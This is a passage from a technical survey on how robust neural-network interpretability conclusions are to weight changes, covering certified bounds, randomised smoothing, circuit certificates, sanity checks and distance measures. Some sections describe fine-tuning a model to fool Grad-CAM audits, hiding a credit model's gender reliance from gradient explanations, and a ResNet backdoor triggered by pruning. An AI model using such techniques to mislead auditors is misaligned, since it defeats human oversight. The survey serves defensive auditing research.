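
The second theorem provides such a bound, for changes to any number of layers. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, meaning that a weight change of length ‖Δ‖ never moves the list of output scores by more than L‖Δ‖. If the winning class leads by γ, any change that flips the prediction must satisfy:

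‖Δ‖ ≥ γ ÷ (√2 × L)

The √2 appears because the lead shrinks fastest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount c. The lead then shrinks by 2c, while the list of scores moves only √2c. In the example, L is the length of the input, 5, so the bound is 1/(5√2), or 0.141. This equals the true minimum because the network has only one layer. In deeper networks the bound is usually lower than the true minimum.

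### Replacing the prediction with a conclusion

The second theorem extends to interpretability conclusions, although the extension below does not come from Evans and Tanner. Let m be the conclusion margin, and let K be the fastest rate at which m can change anywhere within a distance ρ of the original weights. Then:

r ≥ the smaller of ρ and m ÷ K

The √2 disappears because m is already a single number. The bound also does not account for the behaviour budget, but it remains valid because a budget only rules out some of the changes. It can be very conservative. For the projected explanation in the credit model, such a bound could never exceed 0.60, although the radius with the outputs fixed is infinite.

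In the two-class example, the gradient of A's lead over B is (1 − 0.4, 0.5 − 0.7), or (0.6, −0.2). The conclusion "the first input matters more" therefore has a margin of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Each of the four weights can change this margin at a rate of at most 1, so K is 2 and the radius is at least 0.4/2 = 0.2.

Now suppose both scores for the input (3, 4) must stay the same. The first-order estimate m ÷ ‖Pa‖ gives a radius of 1.41, but the true radius is only 0.40. At that distance the weights are about (0.77, 0.67) and (0.63, 0.53), the scores are still 5 and 4, and the two inputs matter equally. The estimate is too large because the margin falls slowly at first, while both gradient scores shrink. It falls seven times as fast once the second gradient score passes through zero and grows with the opposite sign. The bound of 0.2 remains valid because K is the fastest rate anywhere in range.

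How hard it is to find K depends on the method. The score of a fixed probe is the output of a network that stops at the probe's layer, so the tools used for predictions apply directly. The same is true of a sparse autoencoder feature whose score must exceed a fixed threshold.

A proof is harder for gradient maps because their margins consist of derivatives with respect to the inputs, so K depends on how those derivatives change with the weights. Finding K requires a bound on second derivatives, which do not exist in a ReLU network at the kinks where units switch on or off. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x + b) with x = 1 and b = −0.999 has an output of 0.001 and a gradient of 1. Lowering b by 0.002 changes the output by only 0.001, but the gradient drops to 0, a jump that no finite K covers.

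One way around this is to prove that no unit switches within the distance ρ, but in a network with millions of units, some are almost always close to switching. Another is to replace ReLU with a smooth function, but this changes the network. A third is to allow for both states of any unit that might switch. Circuit scores from edge attribution patching have the same problem, because they also contain gradients.

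### A certificate for gradient maps

Wicker and colleagues take the third approach. They let each weight W vary between W − γ|W| and W + γ|W|, where γ is a percentage. Layer by layer, they calculate the lowest and highest value each unit could take, then work backward through the network to do the same for the gradients. This gives a range for every pixel's score in the gradient map. If no map within these ranges is close enough to the one an attacker wants, no weight change within the limits can make the attack succeed. The method takes about as much computation as running the network four times.

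Networks trained in the usual way got no useful certificates. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the width of the ranges during training, with γ set to 1%, and tested the resulting networks at 2.5%. For many test images, they could then prove that no weight change within that limit would move the map to any of 20 target positions near the corners. Accuracy fell by about 3% for the chest X-rays and 5% for photographs of skin conditions, and by 20% for images of blood cells, the most difficult case.

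This is a certificate against weight changes, but only those limited to a percentage of each weight's value. A weight of zero cannot move under such a limit, and the weight on taxes in the credit model starts at zero. One could therefore prove that gender stays the most important input in that model as long as no weight changes by 80% or more, but the proof would not cover the bank's manipulation. Certifying an overturning radius measured in straight-line distance would require limits that let every weight move by the same absolute amount.

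### Why the bounds are loose

Ranges widen quickly because the possible variations add up even when the contributions themselves cancel. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 contributions of roughly +1 or −1, which nearly cancel and leave a total of 30. If each can vary by 2.5%, the calculated range for the total is 5 to 55. The next layer starts from ranges like this one and widens them further. Wicker and colleagues certified networks with over half a million weights, but not larger designs such as VGG16, for which the ranges became too wide to prove anything. Their method also cannot handle pooling or batch normalisation, two common components of image classifiers.

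A Lipschitz constant can grow in a similar way. A simple estimate multiplies together the maximum factor by which each later layer can stretch its input. Ten layers that can each double their input give a factor of 1,024, even if no actual signal is stretched that much. Evans and Tanner tested a ten-layer linear network and found that the resulting bound was much closer to the smallest changes they could identify than this worst case suggests.

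They also tested their bound on a ResNet18 trained with a hidden flaw that is activated by pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero). For one image, the winning class led by 2.55 and L was about 564, which gives a bound of 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights moved them by 0.0020, and the prediction stayed the same. It flipped only at 17%, when the weights had moved by 0.0914, nearly 30 times the bound.

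The smallest change that flips this prediction could be well below 0.0914, because pruning isn't designed to find the most damaging direction. The lower figure isn't strictly proved, because Evans and Tanner estimated L from the rates of change at one setting of the weights, and the theorem requires a value that holds across the whole range.

They compared the two approaches on the language model Phi-2 by asking how far each would let them simplify a weight matrix without changing the outputs. They measured this by the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it uses, which starts at 2,560. On the examples tested, the estimate based on the first theorem allowed the rank to be reduced to about 1,900, and the Lipschitz bound allowed a reduction to about 2,100. The gap is modest, but the first figure relies on a local approximation and the second on an estimated constant.

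Exact calculation avoids loose bounds but is extremely slow. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, mention a 2020 method by Goldberger and colleagues that finds the smallest weight change needed to remove a watermark. Goldberger and colleagues tested it on a network with only 150 hidden neurons.

### Smoothing over the weights

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers, so it works with any design. Bansal and colleagues used it to protect watermarks that identify stolen networks. The owner trains the network to give unusual labels to a set of "trigger" images, and another network that gives the same labels is probably a copy. To test for the watermark, Bansal and colleagues add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, measure the accuracy on the trigger images, and repeat this 10,000 times.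 The median accuracy is the smoothed score.

Moving the original weights by a distance ε shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but the old and new distributions still overlap. The new median therefore can't fall below the Φ(−ε/σ) quantile of the original results, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε equals σ, this is the 16th percentile.

With σ = 1, Bansal and colleagues certified that the smoothed trigger accuracy of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 would stay at 100% for weight changes up to 0.6, at least 51% for changes up to 1, and at least 5% for changes up to 1.2. One pass of fine-tuning moved the weights by 2.9 at a low learning rate and by 20 at a rate ten times higher. The smoothed accuracy was still 100% after 50 passes at either rate, so the watermark lasted far longer than the certificate guaranteed. Training the network to withstand the noise reduced its ordinary accuracy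 from 89.3% to 86.0%.

The same formula would work for a yes-or-no conclusion, although the paper doesn't discuss this. If the conclusion holds in a share p of the model's noisy copies, it will still hold in most noisy copies of the changed model after any weight change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). This distance is 1.28σ for a share of 90% and 2.33σ for 99%. Even if the conclusion held in all of 10,000 sampled copies, the distance that could be guaranteed with 99.9% confidence would be only about 3.2σ.

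The certificate would cover a smoothed conclusion, such as "gender is the most important input in most noisy copies of this network". It wouldn't guarantee that gender ranks first in the network itself, before or after the change. It also wouldn't show that the explanation is right. Heo and colleagues' false heatmaps mostly survived random noise, so smoothing might certify them too.

In large networks, the certified distance is much smaller than the noise, whose total length is about σ√n for n weights, or 5,000σ for ResNet50. If the explanation survives noise of up to 10% of the weights' length, the certified distance is at most 0.0064% of that length. The certificate would therefore not cover rounding the weights to 8 bits, a routine form of compression. This rounding would typically move the weights by about 0.9% of their length, assuming they are normally distributed and the grid spans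 four standard deviations either side of zero.

Adding noise to only 250,000 weights, such as those in a small LoRA correction, would make the certified distance ten times as large for the same total length of noise. The guarantee would then apply only to changes in those weights.

Smoothing also can't use a behaviour budget to certify larger distances, because its guarantee covers every weight change of a given length, including destructive ones. Bansal and colleagues found that a targeted weight change of length 1.8 reduced a classifier's accuracy to 8.4%, and they argue that certifying larger distances is therefore meaningless. With a budget, larger distances can still matter, because destructive changes no longer count.

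### What the circuit certificates cover

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to the dataset used to find a circuit. They delete each example at random with probability q, run an ordinary circuit-discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component in the certified circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. If its absence passes the same test, they certify that it is outside the circuit. Otherwise they certify neither and leave the component out.

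With 99.9% confidence, these certified decisions stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where:

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(q), rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and q = 0.6, r is 1. Raising q to 0.99 increases r to 59. The table compares ordinary circuits with certified ones at the size where each was most accurate. Size is the share of channels kept in ResNet-101, an image classifier, and the share of edges kept in GPT-2. Accuracy is measured with only the circuit running.

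| Model and task | Edits covered | Size: ordinary / certified | Accuracy: ordinary / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet classes | 1 | 70.0% / 33.6% | 83% / 95% |
| GPT-2, indirect object identification | 9 | 30.0% / 12.9% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-2, same task with longer prompts | 42 | 20.0% / 12.5% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-2, choosing a later year | 50 | 4.0% / 1.0% | 100% / 100% |

The certified circuits are smaller because they leave out components that depend on a few examples. The gain in accuracy for ResNet-101 is harder to interpret. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of the class it was meant to explain, so a circuit biased towards that class on every image would also score well.

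The largest numbers of edits come from deleting almost all the prompts. Each GPT-2 dataset had 100 prompts, so with q = 0.99 a run used one on average. The surviving components are those that appear with almost any prompt, which fits the earlier finding that a circuit's strongest edges are its most stable.

None of this limits what a weight change could do, because every run uses the same weights. One could adapt the method by adding noise to the weights instead of deleting examples, and certify the components that most of the noisy copies agree on. This would be much slower. For ResNet-101, Anani and colleagues score each image once and reuse the scores, so 1,000 runs take 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1 second for a single run. Noisy weights would require new scores for every run, and 1,000 runs without reuse took about 17 minutes.

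*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead certifies that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's. One guarantee covers every input within a small region around chosen examples. The other covers every value that the parts outside the circuit could take as the network's input varies over such a region. Researchers usually test only a few of these "patching" values, such as zero or the average.

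To obtain the proofs, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network and use a verifier, a program that checks whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance. They remove components one at a time and keep each removal only if the proof still succeeds. The table compares this method with one that checks only sampled inputs. Every circuit found with the verifier has the guarantee, so the fourth column gives the share of circuits found by sampling that also passed the check across the whole region.

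| Dataset | Components in network | Circuit size: sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that passed | Time: sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s / 50 min |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 3 min |

A circuit with a guarantee therefore needs only one to three extra components, but takes thousands of times as long to obtain. When the proofs covered patching values, 33% to 63% of the circuits found by patching in zeros or averages passed, and the proofs took up to 90 minutes.

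These guarantees also apply only to fixed weights. Extending them to weight changes in every layer would be difficult, because the verifier would have to handle products of uncertain weights and uncertain activations. Changing only one layer is easier. For a fixed input, the activations entering that layer don't change, so its outputs depend linearly on its weights, as in Evans and Tanner's first theorem. A verifier that can handle a range of inputs could then, in principle, handle a range of weights in that layer. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, so even this narrower certificate would for now be limited to small networks.

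## Does a small overturning change mean the conclusion was wrong?

A small overturning radius means that a slightly different network would get a different explanation, which does not by itself make the original conclusion wrong. The explanation can change for three reasons. The method may give a false explanation of the changed network. The weight change may have altered how the network works, so the explanation should be different. Or several explanations may fit the network equally well, and the weight change only affected which one the method returned.

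A true conclusion can have a tiny radius. If a model computes 0.51x₁ + 0.50x₂, it is true that the first input has more effect, because its weight is larger. Moving the weights by 0.007 makes them equal. The method is right before and after the change, and the radius is small only because the two inputs matter almost equally.

### Telling the cases apart

An explanation implies predictions. For example, if a map marks a region as important, blanking out that region should lower the class score. One way to find out what happened is therefore to test the predictions of both the old and the new explanation on the changed network. The table is a proposal, not taken from the literature.

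| Old explanation predicts well | New explanation predicts well | Likely reason for the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The method misreports the changed network |
| No | Yes | The mechanism changed |
| Yes | Yes | Several explanations fit |
| No | No | The method or the test is unsuitable |

The attack that made goldfish photographs rank highest for a neuron changed the mechanism, because the neuron really did respond most to goldfish afterwards. The anchoring circuits for high numbers are closer to the third row, because the base model's circuit often still worked after instruction tuning.

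Whether a flip shows an error also depends on what the conclusion is about. If it concerns only how a network responds to a set of inputs, a weight change that preserves every output on that set can't make it false, so a flip must be the method's error. But such a change can make a conclusion about internal parts false. In the earlier example with two equal activations, the network switched from using one to using the other without changing any output, and a good method should detect that.

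### The pixel-removal check

Heo and colleagues tested the objection that their fine-tuning had changed the network's reasoning as well as its heatmaps. They used a DenseNet121 fine-tuned to lower the Grad-CAM scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. Its accuracy had fallen from 74.4% to 73.1%.

The check removes parts of an image step by step, starting with those the map scores highest, and records how far the network's score for the predicted class falls. A faster fall means the parts the map scores highly are important to the network's prediction. Heo and colleagues tested both the original and the manipulated network, removing parts in the order given by the original map, in the order given by the manipulated map, and in random order. They averaged the results over 10,000 validation images.

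When removal followed the original map, the two networks' curves were almost identical, so the manipulated network still relied on much the same regions as before. When removal followed the manipulated map, both networks' scores fell much less, even less than with random removal. Heo and colleagues conclude that the new map is a wrong interpretation.

A map can do worse than random here because the fine-tuning pushed the most important pixels to the bottom of the ranking. Following the new map's ranking removes those pixels late, whereas a random order removes some of them early.

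In this case the original conclusion was broadly right, and Grad-CAM's explanation of the changed network was misleading. Grad-CAM still computed the gradients correctly; the error was in inferring from them what the network relies on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classifies such errors as a mismatch between the quantity someone measures and the claim they make about it.

The check could also help an auditor who has only the manipulated network. Comparing that network's map with a random order would have shown that something was wrong, although a manipulator who expected this test might find a way to pass it. Heo and colleagues report the check for only one of their 24 manipulated models, so it doesn't establish that the others kept their reasoning. The check also averages over 10,000 images, which can hide changes in individual ones.

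### What removal checks can miss

Images with missing pixels look unlike anything in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Hooker and colleagues, who showed that a map can seem faithful in a pixel-removal test only because the network handles unnatural images badly. Comparing several removal orders helps, since they all damage the image, but it may not be enough. Removing one solid patch makes an image unnatural in a different way than removing scattered pieces does.

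*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing removal tests often distinguish poorly between valid attribution methods and random maps. Heo and colleagues' test did separate the original map from a random order, so it avoided that particular failure.

One remedy, ROAR, retrains the network on images with pixels removed so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) points out that such tests change the model being explained. This is a particular problem for studying weight changes, because retraining also changes the weights, possibly by more than the change under study.

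Removal checks also don't verify that an altered image produces its output through the same internal pathway as the original, according to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025). The two DenseNets could therefore use the same pixels but process them differently.

When researchers remove internal components instead of pixels, the result may depend on what replaces them. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that affected how Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so the neurons seem to supply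 something the model needs for all of them. Someone who tried only zeros might have concluded that the neurons stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

Planted evidence, such as the patch of noise that Bhalla and colleagues added to chest X-rays, is more reliable because the researchers can move it and check whether the predictions change accordingly. But it is available only for models and datasets built for the purpose.

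### Explanations that never change

An explanation can also be too stable. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can help debug a model only if its output depends on what the model has learned. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, progressively from the output layer to the input, and compared the saliency maps at each stage. They also randomised each layer on its own.

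The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so these methods passed. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, hardly changed, and neither did those from a version of Grad-CAM combined with it. Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had lost their training, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately. These methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

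In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. If a method gives the same map for a network trained on real diagnoses and one trained on shuffled ones, it can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the methods that failed its tests to an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without using a network. Its output can look like a convincing explanation, because a bird's edges are often what one would expect a bird classifier to use. By the definition used here, any conclusion drawn from an edge detector has an infinite overturning radius, as does one from a rule that answers "gender" for every loan model, even though neither provides any information about the network.

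Passing the randomisation test is a weak requirement, though. If the random weights are unrelated to the trained ones and similar in overall length, the distance between them is about √2 times that length. A map therefore only has to change under a very large weight change, with no limit on how much the model's behaviour changes too. Heo and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes the test, yet they were still able to fool it. The test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way.

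Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of an untrained network. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this version. This is a better test of sensitivity because the researchers know how the mechanism differs and where the map should move.

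Other kinds of methods need similar tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which standard brain-imaging analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper describes randomised networks in which probes still recover information and sparse autoencoders still find apparently interpretable features. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and checking whether the trained one gives a clearly stronger result.

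A radius should therefore come with evidence that the method's result changes when the mechanism does. In the credit model, the bank's trick doesn't affect the gradient projected onto the data, but that gradient does change if the bank actually makes the model less discriminatory. The rule that always returns "gender" gives the same result after either change.

### When several explanations fit

Some fragile conclusions assume that there is a single correct explanation to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true,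 or it could check for "A but not B" and "B but not A" separately.

The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network as if it were a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then found ways to interpret each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, an average of 535.8 per circuit and about 45,500 in total. They also started with the two algorithms above and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

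As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

If many explanations meet the same standard, a discovery method has to choose between them by some other criterion, such as a slightly higher score or the order of its search. A tiny weight change can then alter the choice, even if both explanations are valid before and after the change. In that case, the conclusion "this circuit computes XOR" remains true, and the only error is the claim that no other circuit does, which was already false before the weights changed.

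These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might differ, but later work suggests that the problem persists. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a network's size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the right answer scores well above the alternatives, these circuits also make the same prediction.

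Yavuz found similar redundancy in three language models with one to two billion parameters. He used two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* with the intermediate answer "Simba" and the final answer "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question about the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

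### Whether the differences matter

Different circuits may be different samples of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a sequence-copying task, varying only how common the words in the sequence were. The circuits contained different edges, but circuits found with rare words generally worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

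They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, then disabled components to confirm that the models used different ones for the two tasks. Using the same analysis, they found differences in both structure and function. Running a comparison like this before and after a weight change could help show whether a new circuit means a new mechanism.

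Mahale (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*. He searched for the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 using thousands of combinations of published analysis settings, and converted each circuit into a statement about how large it was and which layers it mainly used. Pairs of these combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour came from early layers, and the next most common was that it came from late ones. The circuits weren't interchangeable either, because knowing whether one got a particular prompt right was almost no help in predicting whether another would.

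Many of these circuits were poor explanations to begin with. A third had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. But when Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only their location, the statements still differed 27% of the time, versus 38% for random circuits.

The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed and varied the inputs, whereas Mahale varied the method. His study covers one model and one task, but it shows that researchers can't assume two different circuits are equivalent without testing whether each performs the other's function.

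Conflicting explanations may still be useful. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They also describe a dispute over whether a method for finding concepts inside networks misrepresented the mechanism by activating dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues, who defended the method, replied in part that its explanations still let people predict and control the model.

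Whether this defence works depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose either of two pathways is enough to produce an unsafe behaviour. An explanation that mentions only one may predict the behaviour perfectly, but the behaviour will continue if a team disables that pathway. An explanation that mentions only the other may be equally simple, so simplicity doesn't settle which to prefer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions in such cases. Disabling each pathway separately and then both together would show that either is enough, which is a more accurate conclusion than naming one of them.

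### Narrower claims

When dropping a little data reverses a result, Broderick and colleagues recommend treating the result as less applicable to populations that differ somewhat from the one in the study, rather than discarding it. The reversal also doesn't imply that the statistical model was wrong.

Much of this advice carries over to networks. Later versions of a model are like the slightly different populations to which someone might apply a study's findings. If a conclusion about an early snapshot has a small radius, researchers can limit the claim to that snapshot and repeat the analysis after further training. They can also choose a claim with a larger margin. "Gender is one of the two most important inputs" may survive a change that overturns "gender is the most important input", and a claim about a circuit's shared core may survive when its full list of edges does not.

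In one respect, fragility is less damaging to a conclusion about a network than to one from an economic study. Economists use a sample to learn about a population they can't observe in full, so a result that depends on a handful of people is weak evidence about everyone else. Researchers with access to a network have all of its weights, and a conclusion they have established about those weights remains true even if it would be false of slightly different ones.

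But narrowing the claim doesn't help when the method misrepresents the network. If a few households are dropped from a survey, the average is still correct for those that remain. The manipulated Grad-CAM maps, however, were misleading about the network that produced them, so limiting the conclusion to that network would not have made it true. If a method can make this kind of error, its conclusions need support from a different kind of test, even when they concern only one set of weights.

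## How can results from different methods be compared on one scale?

A common scale needs a measure of weight change that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices, but straight-line distance depends on how the network's weights happen to be scaled. As *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged.

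Suppose a unit's incoming and outgoing weights each have length 1. Disconnecting the unit means setting its outgoing weights to zero, which moves the weights a distance of 1. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input. But the outgoing weights now have length 0.1, so disconnecting the unit takes a change of only 0.1.

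The overturning radius has the same problem. In the earlier example of two units with equal activations, a weight change of 1.41 switched the output from one unit to the other. Multiplying both activations by 10 and dividing their output weights by 10 reduces the required change to 0.14. A developer could make the same conclusion look sturdy or fragile by choosing the scale.

Rescaling alone can overturn a conclusion, such as a ranking of units by how much their activations vary across inputs. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that rescaling each unit separately can put the units in any order without changing any output, provided every unit's activations vary. Multiplying each unit's variance by the squared length of its outgoing weights gives a ranking that rescaling cannot change.

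### Removing arbitrary differences

One remedy is to choose a standard scale before measuring, for example by rescaling each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. A unit with lengths of 10 and 0.1 then goes back to 1 and 1. This works because rescaling doesn't change the product of incoming and outgoing weights. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that some training algorithms already use this property. Rescaling one unit changes the lengths for its neighbours, so the process has to be repeated across the network until the lengths settle.

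Another option is to take the smallest distance over all equivalent scalings. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) says this may be difficult to compute and instead uses a distance based on paths through the network.

Neither remedy covers every weight change that leaves the outputs unchanged. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) also notes this limit of scale-invariant measures. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) shuffled the neurons in one block of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, together with their connections. The block's outputs stayed the same to within rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its neuron weights and those of the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Shuffling the attention heads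 in a block of Qwen2.5-7B raised the relative distance between the two versions from 0.5% to 68%.

Whether a shuffle should count as a change depends on the conclusion. The earlier head swap in GPT-2 showed that a shuffle can overturn a claim that a specific numbered head does something, but not a claim that some head in the layer does it. Comparisons between methods should avoid claims about numbered components, because these would have a radius of zero under any distance that ignores swaps.

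### Four ways to measure a change

The simplest improvement on plain distance is to divide the length of each layer's change by the length of that layer's weights. The result then stays the same if one layer is multiplied by 10 and the next is divided by 10, but it still changes if a single unit is rescaled. *Learning by Turning* (2021) instead applies a relative limit to each neuron. This is stricter, because an update that meets the limit for every neuron also meets it for the whole layer.

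Relative changes can compound with depth, so *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) measures distance with a product over the layers. For example, if 30 layers can each amplify a signal by 1% more than before, the total amplification can grow by 1.01³⁰ − 1, or about 35%, while the average increase per layer is only 1%.

The fraction of weights changed is the measure closest to a breakdown point, because each changed weight counts once, however far it moves. Rescaling doesn't affect it if any nonzero change counts, but in practice researchers have to choose a threshold. *TopoTuner* (2026) counts weights that moved by more than 0.000001 and finds that full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems changed 15% to 31% of the weights in three language models.

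*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of weights. Some of this sparsity could come from rounding. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, describes training runs in which 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, because the 16-bit format rounded small updates away. When Altaf stored the weights in 32 bits, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

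Rank, the number of independent directions in a change, doesn't reflect the change's overall size. Multiplying an update by a thousand leaves all five of the rank measures that Altaf compares unchanged. The measures also disagree with one another. By one measure, an ordinary fine-tuning update had 97% of the maximum possible rank, close to the 99.6% of pure noise, but by another, noise had 4.5 times the update's rank. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the measures weight these differently.

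The fourth option is to compare outputs. This works even for networks of different designs, and rescaling or shuffling the weights doesn't affect it. But it measures what the behaviour budget already limits, so it can't also measure how far the weights moved. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) tracked changes in both weights and outputs during the later training of Pythia models. The squared weight distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The difference in outputs grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2, so doubling the steps raises it by only about 15%.

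The credit model from earlier shows how much the choice matters. The published change is over a thousand times as large as the smallest change that hides gender in the gradient explanation. The table gives new calculations for both.

| Measure | Smallest change | Published change |
|---|---|---|
| Length relative to the original weights | 1.07 | 1,189 |
| Fraction of weights changed | 2/3 | 2/3 |
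| Rank | 1 | 1 |
| Change in applicants' outputs | 0 | 0 |

Only relative length distinguishes the two. It is probably most useful to report the relative length of the weight change in each layer, calculated after fixing the scale, and to measure separately how much the outputs changed. The fraction of weights changed and the rank of the change can describe what kind of change it was.

### How far do routine changes move the weights?

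A radius of 2% is hard to interpret without knowing what else moves the weights by 2%, so the table lists some routine changes and their sizes. The figure for 8-bit rounding is calculated assuming normally distributed weights, and the figure for unrelated networks is calculated assuming unrelated weight vectors of equal length.

| Change | Relative weight change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training or reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B | under 0.5% | Altaf |
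| Instruction tuning, Mistral-7B | 0.6% | Wang |
| Rounding to 8 bits | about 0.9% | calculation |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | Wang |
| Instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | Wang |
| Rounding to 4 bits (NVFP4 format) | 9.5% | *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) |
| Instruction tuning, Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% | Wang |
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics, Qwen2.5 | 30% or more | Wang |
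| Two unrelated networks | about 141% | calculation |

Rounding Qwen2.5-7B's weights to 4 bits would move them about six times as far as instruction tuning did, even though rounding is meant to preserve the model's behaviour and instruction tuning is meant to change it. These yardsticks therefore show whether a routine change is large enough to overturn a conclusion, but not whether it is in the right direction to do so.

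Changes in a model's output can also be measured on a common scale. Kishino and colleagues measured the divergence between language models' predictions in bits per byte of text. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed were about 0.1 apart. The median divergence was 0.40 for fine-tuning, 0.44 for 8-bit rounding and 0.49 for 4-bit rounding. The 8-bit figure is surprisingly high. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 8-bit copies of three small chat models gave almost exactly the same likelihood to the original models' replies. The two studies used different models, texts and measures, so these figures are more useful for comparing changes within one study than as general benchmarks.

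Rounding can also show how a conclusion weakens as the weights move further from their original values. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to between 8 and 4 bits and kept the original sparse autoencoder. A feature "survived" if the correlation between its values before and after rounding was above 0.9. The estimates in the second column use the same assumptions as the 8-bit figure above.

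| Bits | Estimated weight change | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
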